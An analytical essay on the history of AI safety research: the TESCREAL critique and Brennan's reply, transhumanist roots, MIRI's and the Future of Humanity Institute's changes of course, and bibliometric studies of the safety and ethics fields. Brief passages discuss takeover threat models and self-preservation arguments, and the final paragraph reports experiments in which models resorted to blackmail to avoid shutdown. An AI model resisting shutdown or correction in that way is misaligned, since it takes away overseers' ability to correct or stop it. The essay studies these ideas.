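In the same issue, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres tried to explain the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do whatever a person can. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Torres spent ten years in the movement they criticise and worked on AI safety there. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the pursuit of AGI.

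Gebru and Torres point to seven linked ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Two of them are transhumanism and effective altruism. Extropianism adds to transhumanism the hope of settling space and creating many new kinds of mind, and cosmism is nearly the same. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism is the movement for better reasoning that grew around Yudkowsky. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

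*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists three kinds of evidence: writings by leading figures, investigative journalism about money and ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. This evidence can show that connections exist, but not how many people held these beliefs and went into other work, or how many came to AI without them.

The critics' argument has four parts, concerning people, ideas, ancestry and effects on research. The overlap in people is real. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and published a foundational paper on existential risk in 2002. The forum post *Transhumanism and AI* acknowledges this history and concludes that transhumanists can also be cautious about AI.

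Torres overstates the overlap in one case, telling Hendrix that both Hassabis and Legg had a fairly extensive history in the movement before they founded DeepMind. Legg did, but Hassabis did not, according to his biographer, Mallaby.

The shared ideas are that AGI with the right values would solve nearly every problem and that AGI without them would probably kill everyone. Jaiswal summarizes these as "two sides of the same coin". Yudkowsky's history fits this rather well. He believed the first idea in 1997 and the second by 2003, and wanted to build a superintelligence in both years.

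The ancestry is harder to establish. Julian Huxley, a biologist and a leading figure in Britain's Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, dates the movement to the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres distinguish an older eugenics, whose supporters tried to control who had children, from a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called the early transhumanist idea "eugenics on steroids" because its supporters hoped to go beyond the human species rather than just perfect it. Later transhumanists thought a superintelligence could do the engineering.

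Huxley used the word "transhumanism" about thirty years before the mailing lists began, and Yudkowsky named Pournelle and Vinge as his sources, not Huxley. People can inherit an idea without knowing its history, but a historian needs evidence of who read whom to show that they did. Both sides can cite Yudkowsky's early views on intelligence. As a boy he believed that differences in intelligence were the worst unfairness, which is the sort of preoccupation Gebru and Torres trace to eugenics. But he wanted technology to correct the unfairness for everybody, whereas the older eugenicists wanted to stop some people from having children.

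Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI uses enormous resources and produces systems that nobody can test properly because they have no defined purpose. They add that companies escape responsibility by describing their products as if they were people, and that calling the enterprise "safety" distracts from harm the companies are already doing. Gebru and Torres would prefer AI built for specific, well-defined tasks. These effects all concern the companies of recent years, and none involves decision theory.

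Torres's boldest claim, in the conversation with Hendrix, is that without these ideologies people "almost certainly would not be talking about AGI". But Turing and Good discussed machines more intelligent than people decades before the Extropians list began. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) cites Wiener's 1960 warning to show that fear of such machines is as old as AI. The claim is more convincing about funding and timing, since DeepMind's founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky.

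Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people at AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know how close their work is to them. They are explaining what drives the race, not every participant's beliefs. Their account helps explain who noticed the problem in the early days of AI safety, because people who expect technology to remake humanity will probably take superhuman machines seriously sooner than others. It may also explain why early safety researchers ranked the distant future above present harms. It explains their conclusions less well, as the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky shows.

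### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, the writer Ozy Brennan says the label has some use. An outsider may need a name for what Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen have in common. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both accept voting and free speech.

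Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may be persuaded that AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism. Reviewers had made similar complaints about some of the special issue's papers before *First Monday* published it. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the reviewers had called the work too negative about a community or too general about people. He thought this was unfair to empirical papers and reflected pressure not to criticise colleagues. The contributors then reviewed one another's work.

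Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree more about facts than about philosophy. Ord estimates a one in 1,000 chance that climate change will cause human extinction. A longtermist who saw no greater threat would take that very seriously, and might even consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists give priority to AI because they think it is more dangerous. To use invented figures, if one person put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and another put it at 0.01%, the first would rank AI above climate change and the second would rank it below, even if they cared equally about future people.

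This internalist explanation of the ranking is good but incomplete, because it doesn't explain the estimates. A shared culture could easily have influenced them while there was so little evidence.

Critics and defenders both sometimes come close to the genetic fallacy. In the conversation with Hendrix, Torres objected that white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley had devised almost all of this vision of the future. That is a reason to ask whose interests they overlooked, but it does not make a superintelligence any less dangerous. Brennan ends by tracing Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress, and asks what would happen to premature babies and disabled people who depend on machines. That is a fair question about Torres's proposals, but Torres could be wrong about economic growth and still be right about where the companies' ideas came from.

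### More than one transhumanism

Historians of transhumanism have found more variety than a single bundle suggests. Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writings from the 1960s onwards on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three distinct conceptions of the future after humanity. The title of her paper, *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, includes the name of Yudkowsky's 1996 web page.

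In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of the future. Some transhumanists expected revolutionary change, some hoped for gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and others wanted to reduce existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation would last. Early AI safety is closest to the last group, so its founders' transhumanism does not explain why they chose caution when other transhumanists did not.

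Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* gives Gebru and Torres some support on ancestry. It traces transhumanist politics back to the early twentieth century and describes several forms of it. It also connects such visions of the future with the combination of Darwin's theory and Mendel's genetics, which eugenicists also used. But a shared scientific background is a looser connection than descent, and many other modern ideas have the same background.

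Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, explains the turn from hope to fear as a strategy of effective altruism. In this account, effective altruists reversed transhumanist optimism and emphasised safety while continuing to advocate the same technologies. That might describe how some of them later sought influence over policy, but it can't be how the worry began, because Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2002, and Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in 2002, about nine years before effective altruism had a name.

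People inside the movement also get the order of events wrong. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a question posted on LessWrong, credits the rationalist and effective altruist communities with the first significant efforts to build the field, but the Singularity Institute was several years older than either community.

### Whose safety

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, build on work by Ahmed's group and by Gebru and Torres. They also draw on the Caribbean philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he represented all humanity. Silva and Oduro suspect that AI safety researchers do something similar when they count extinction as a catastrophe but racism as mere bias.

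To test this, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They also stated in advance which results would count against their hypothesis. For example, they expected research on race to stay out of the conferences where safety researchers publish, so growth there alongside safety research would have contradicted their prediction.

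Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one class and defined research on discrimination as ethics. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore normally count as ethics, which helps explain why no safety paper made race central. The three papers out of 254 are better evidence, because a paper in any class could have used the vocabulary of safety.

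Machine learning researchers in general also neglected race. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those that focused on race. At the seven other conferences, only about one paper in 600 focused on it. At that rate, 2,182 safety papers would include about four. The difference between four and none is small enough that the classification rule could explain it.

Silva and Oduro conclude that safety researchers neglect anti-Blackness because of their community's intellectual roots. This goes beyond their data. A count of papers from 2020 onwards can show what a field leaves out, but not whether the omission comes from eugenics, from the habits of machine learning or from a judgement that extinction is worse. The omission matters whatever its cause, and a company can correct it without first establishing that cause. NVIDIA's safety framework, for example, already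 covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale.

### Decision theory and the assumption of agents

Silva and Oduro, like Gebru and Torres, try to explain why people worry about superintelligence at all, or why they rank it above present harms. To explain why one institute worked on decision theory, they would have to find what distinguished its researchers from other transhumanists.

| Person | Connection with transhumanism | What they thought needed work |
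|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extropians list | Giving an AI goals that survive its changes to itself |
| Hanson | Extropians list | How an economy of machines would grow and keep the peace |
| Wei Dai | Extropians list | How people solve philosophical problems |
| Bostrom | Extropians list and World Transhumanist Association | Existential risks in general, and later AI in particular |
| Eric Drexler | His ideas about nanotechnology, which inspired many transhumanists | Ways of organising AI that don't depend on a single agent |

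A background that all five shared cannot explain why they differed. A supporter of Gebru and Torres could argue that it helps explain who noticed puzzles about copies, and transhumanists' frequent talk of copying minds into computers may well have made such puzzles seem more realistic. But an interest in copied minds did not lead Hanson to decision theory, and Drescher came to it through determinism.

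Drexler's own complaint about the field comes closer to explaining its research. Asked about field-building mistakes, he objected that people studying AI safety assume any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals as individuals, each with one point of view and one sequence of actions, and each had to keep its body alive to reproduce. AI systems did not develop under these conditions, so they could resemble animals but need not. Drexler considers even the standard model of a rational agent anthropomorphic, because its inventors meant it as an idealised human.

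If Drexler is right, the mistake affected both the founders' conclusions and their priorities. The rivalry between causal and evidential decision theory matters most for a single agent acting on its own behalf, and much less for a large collection of programs that each do a limited job for somebody. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* explains that Drexler thinks AI could transform the world without agents, not that agents are impossible. He expects much of the safety of such AI to come from how designers put the system together, and less from the goals of its parts.

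The weaker half of Drexler's case is that AI has no evolutionary history. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, whether or not it evolved. But they assumed that the machine had a goal of its own, and Drexler objects to that assumption, as Karnofsky did in 2012. Drexler has left open, however, when people would still want agents, as noted in a summary of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. If people build agents anyway, they will still face the problems that the founders described.

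Most AI researchers and economists shared the founders' model of a rational agent, so transhumanism is unlikely to be its source. In their introduction to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk to effective altruists, the organisers said people adopted the model because AI was so rudimentary when they first discussed its future that they had to extrapolate from human thinking.

Drexler discussed AI safety around 1990, before the Extropians list existed, with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, and in 2018 Drexler joked that he had only just got round to it. If the field had started from his ideas, it would still have had a founder whom transhumanists admired, but it might have paid far less attention to how a single agent should make decisions.

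## How long the founders' influence lasted

When a few birds colonise an island, their descendants carry whatever genes those few happened to have. Biologists call this a founder effect, and it can persist for many generations. A feature of a research field counts as a founder effect only if different founders would probably have left a different one, and if it persists once the founders no longer control the work and their original reasons no longer apply.

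If an agenda changes within a few years of new evidence or new staff, that is evidence against a founder effect. A feature also doesn't count as a founder effect if newcomers keep it because they have examined the arguments for it and found them good.

### A count of events

In 2026 a LessWrong contributor published a table of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, sorted by subject. "Foundations and strategy", which covers agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad questions about humanity's future, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work on actual AI systems grew to about 60%.

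These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because the first period contains only nine events. Six of them concern foundations and strategy, and reclassifying one would move the figure by 11 percentage points. The last period has 82 events, excluding grants and other payments, so 6% is about five events. The number of events on the founders' subjects hardly changed, while the number of other events grew. The compiler also warns that the counts depend on how much information the search found, and the search was by far the most thorough for recent years.

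The early part of the table also has large gaps. It dates MIRI's founding to 2005 because the Singularity Institute turned to AI risk that year, although the organisation began in 2000. Every event it lists before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, so it leaves out the early papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which are the best evidence of what they were working on. Adding those papers would raise the early share, since nearly all of them concerned foundations or strategy. The table is therefore probably right about the direction of the change, but the 67% figure is very unreliable.

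The categories also hide some continuity. The compiler counts value learning as foundations, but counts training AI on people's preferences as technical work. Papers on such training rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard way to make commercial language models useful. If it is considered a form of value specification, work on one of the founders' two favourite problems could be said to have grown under another name. The founders were only a partial influence on this work, however, because Russell and Ng were already studying in 2000 how machines could infer rewards.

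### MIRI changes its plan

MIRI is a better test of founders' influence than the table because Yudkowsky has been there throughout. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon (2024) described how often MIRI's main work had changed.

| Period | MIRI's main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Reaching superhuman AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | Making such an AI safe |
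| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider field to start well |
| 2017 to 2020 | New safety research with much more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a more promising plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

Agent foundations was therefore the main focus for only about four of the organisation's first 24 years. The engineering work that followed did not last long either. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue.

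Bourgon gave two main reasons for the latest change, which MIRI made in 2023 and announced in January 2024. Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, so they thought researchers had even less time to find a technical solution. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week.

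One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more experiments to support regulation. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) instead announced that its agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares had set up and sponsored the team, but had come to doubt that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding, before they decided to part.

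Donors do not seem to have forced MIRI's shift from research to campaigning. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 and expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It did not know whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund campaigning.

This history is evidence against a founder effect on MIRI's choice of problems. MIRI's agent foundations team lasted only while two senior people believed in it, even though the researchers it had recruited were more attached to the subject than those two were. If habit alone had sustained the work, it would probably have continued after they stopped supporting it.

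Yudkowsky's standard of safety changed much less. After 2002 he refused to build a superintelligence until he knew positively that it was safe. Twenty years later he had lost hope that research would provide that assurance in time, so he asked governments to stop everyone else from building one. Bourgon reports that Yudkowsky and Soares now think people should make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, before they try to align a superintelligence. Few people outside transhumanism would propose this, and it resembles Yudkowsky's boyhood hope that technology would correct differences in intelligence. But he still helps to lead MIRI, so this shows only that one founder has been consistent.

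### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's institute closed on 16 April 2024, for reasons that had little to do with the merits of its research. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, blames a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute never managed to spend much of a £13.3 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into the institute's account after the university had approved it.

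Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for most of its life, acknowledges that his history of it is not unbiased, but he also criticises the institute for investing too little in its relationship with the faculty. It deliberately gave little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance and organisational politics. These priorities made room for eccentric people and unfashionable subjects, but they probably also made the institute harder for the university to tolerate. The culture Bostrom created may therefore have contributed to the institute's closure as well as its originality.

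The institute never kept to one agenda. It turned from human enhancement to AI, and in 2017 it started a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. The programme became the institute's largest team and left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Sandberg says the institute generally tried to establish neglected subjects and then hand them over to others. It gave people short contracts and offered extensions to only about 30% of them, mostly those who loved this kind of work. Many former members took their interests to other organisations.

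In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute noted that AI companies, governments and specialised research centres now study questions that one philosophy department had barely tolerated. The institute had every reason to describe its legacy generously, but the claim is largely true. Counting institutions is therefore a poor way to measure influence, since other people continued to think about existential risk after Oxford closed the institute.

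### What survived

Agent foundations faded most clearly. A few independent researchers still work on it, and interest in decision theory at AI companies seems mostly confined to private conversations. The founders' concern with catastrophe has lasted better. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 specialists held between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine of them criticised the field for relying too heavily on theoretical arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yet their most common account of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe was a takeover by a system with the wrong goals, which seven accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected.

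The interviewer had chosen people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews cannot show how widespread that concern is. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. The interviews do show that people can reject much of the founders' reasoning and still accept its conclusion.

The concern also extends beyond the founders' circle. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon thinks public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, were especially important in making this view respectable. Both had made their names in mainstream machine learning, and if they became worried because of what AI systems could do, their concern is evidence of a real problem, or at least of a persuasive case for one, rather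 than of a founder effect.

Vocabulary is better evidence of the founders' influence, because different people might have noticed the same danger but probably wouldn't have invented the same words. Researchers still use "corrigibility", a term from MIRI for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They also discuss "tool AI", which Karnofsky proposed in 2012. At a US Senate meeting in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked participants for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI will cause a disaster. But words can spread without the beliefs that produced them, and governments have started to drop "safety", one of the most important. In 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also removed the word from its name.

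Publishing on forums fits the definition of a founder effect quite well. Yudkowsky wrote on mailing lists and blogs when he had no university post and few journals would have wanted his work. Those conditions have largely disappeared, yet two of the 17 interviewees complained that a large part of safety research still appears only on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where it usually receives less expert review. Researchers who post there avoid long delays and do not have to adapt their work to academic conventions.

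A reader of Bourgon's announcement asked how putting MIRI's main views on LessWrong would help it convince politicians. Someone answered that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times longer than placing an article in the media. Another reader pointed out that MIRI had held its views for decades, so it had had plenty of time. The slowness of academic publishing is a reasonable defence for not formally publishing this month's experiment, but a much weaker one for an argument from 2008.

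Only some of the founders made a habit of academic publishing. Bostrom's institute produced 40 journal papers in its first twenty months, and its staff later published at AI conferences partly to persuade sceptics that safety was a real science. Many newer researchers have followed that example. According to a count on LessWrong, 3,813 separate papers on AI safety appeared in 2025, up from 351 in 2021.

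### Two groups of researchers

Another possible legacy is the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this distance by examining who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from each field and used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

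They found that 83.1% of the collaborations stayed within one field. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall rate because a collaboration between the fields counts in both of their rates but only once in the total. The rates imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one.

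The calculation allows for only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Leaving them out would make the division look sharper than it is.

They also counted how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another through shared co-authors.

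| Maximum number of steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% connected | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real, but pairs of ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected. Much of the difference seems to come from how closely safety researchers work with one another.

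The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The share is still 52.9% when the field labels are randomized, so most of this concentration arises because a few prolific authors dominate any such network.

Even a clear separation need not have come from the founders. Researchers usually write with colleagues who share their methods, conferences and grants, and two branches of machine learning with no history of ideological conflict might look just as far apart. Roytburg and Miller did not make that comparison. Their data also begin in 2020 and leave out the early work, so they cannot show whether the fields were separate from the start or separated later. AI ethics has its own founders, whose training and interests could equally have caused the distance.

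The choice of keywords is another problem. The safety list includes "corrigibility", "tool AI" and "existential risk", along with newer terms such as "jailbreaking", so a researcher who uses the founders' words is more likely to count as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller took the list largely from recent surveys of the field, so it is decent evidence that the founders' vocabulary survives. But because the list helps define who is in the safety group, it is poor evidence that the founders' influence keeps the two groups apart.

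### Why researchers turned to experiments

The turn from theory to experiments is the change that most needs explaining. Evan Hubinger, who used to work at MIRI, said in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* that theory had been the best option when there were no highly capable general systems to test. By then he thought the best work was all experimental, though experimental work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. He had not decided that MIRI had been wrong before.

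Hubinger's case supports the explanation that priorities shifted because the evidence improved, since the same person changed his priorities when the available systems changed. But GPT-4 also impressed people at MIRI, and they turned to politics instead of experiments. People's existing beliefs about how safe an AI must be probably determined which response made sense to them.

Large language models did not start the turn, either. Amodei, Olah and Christiano helped write "Concrete Problems" in 2016, and MIRI shifted towards engineering in 2017, several years before GPT-4. But neural networks had been improving since 2012, and researchers could already run useful experiments on smaller systems.

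New people could have changed the field even if nobody already in it changed their mind. As an invented example, if 70 of a field's 100 researchers work on theory and 900 people join who all prefer experiments, theory's share falls from 70% to 7%, even though every theorist is still working on it. Something like this must have happened in AI safety, given how fast it grew. But the newcomers must have had some reason to prefer experiments, and the obvious one is that there were capable models to experiment on. The growth in numbers and the better evidence are therefore more like parts of the same explanation than competing explanations.

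The influence of money is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to $82 million in 2021, and governments began to spend heavily from 2023. This money paid for many of the new people, but it explains their choice of subject less well. The LessWrong compiler could trace only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, although papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities appeared in 2022 and 2023, but nearly all the grants the compiler found for such tests came in 2024 and 2025. In both cases, researchers seem to have taken up the subject before donors singled it out. However, these figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers, and that money naturally goes to people who study the companies'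 models.

Ngo thinks the experimenters have only partly replaced the founders. He credits Christiano, Olah and a few others with half of a new paradigm, based on machine learning. In his view, the new paradigm has won over effective altruists but has not yet produced results impressive enough to take over. He thinks what he calls the rationalist approach, in which researchers reason about advanced AI from general principles, still needs to be combined with the empiricist one.

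The experiments in which models could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down show why this might be useful. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted such behaviour in their arguments about self-preservation, long before anyone could test it. Jamie Bernardi, another of the 17 interviewees, suggested instead that an AI might seek power because it had learned to do so from people. Either explanation fits a model that blackmails an engineer, but the remedies differ. Removing stories of ambition and treachery from the training data might help if Bernardi is right, but if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a sufficiently capable model would still work out the advantages of blackmail for itself.
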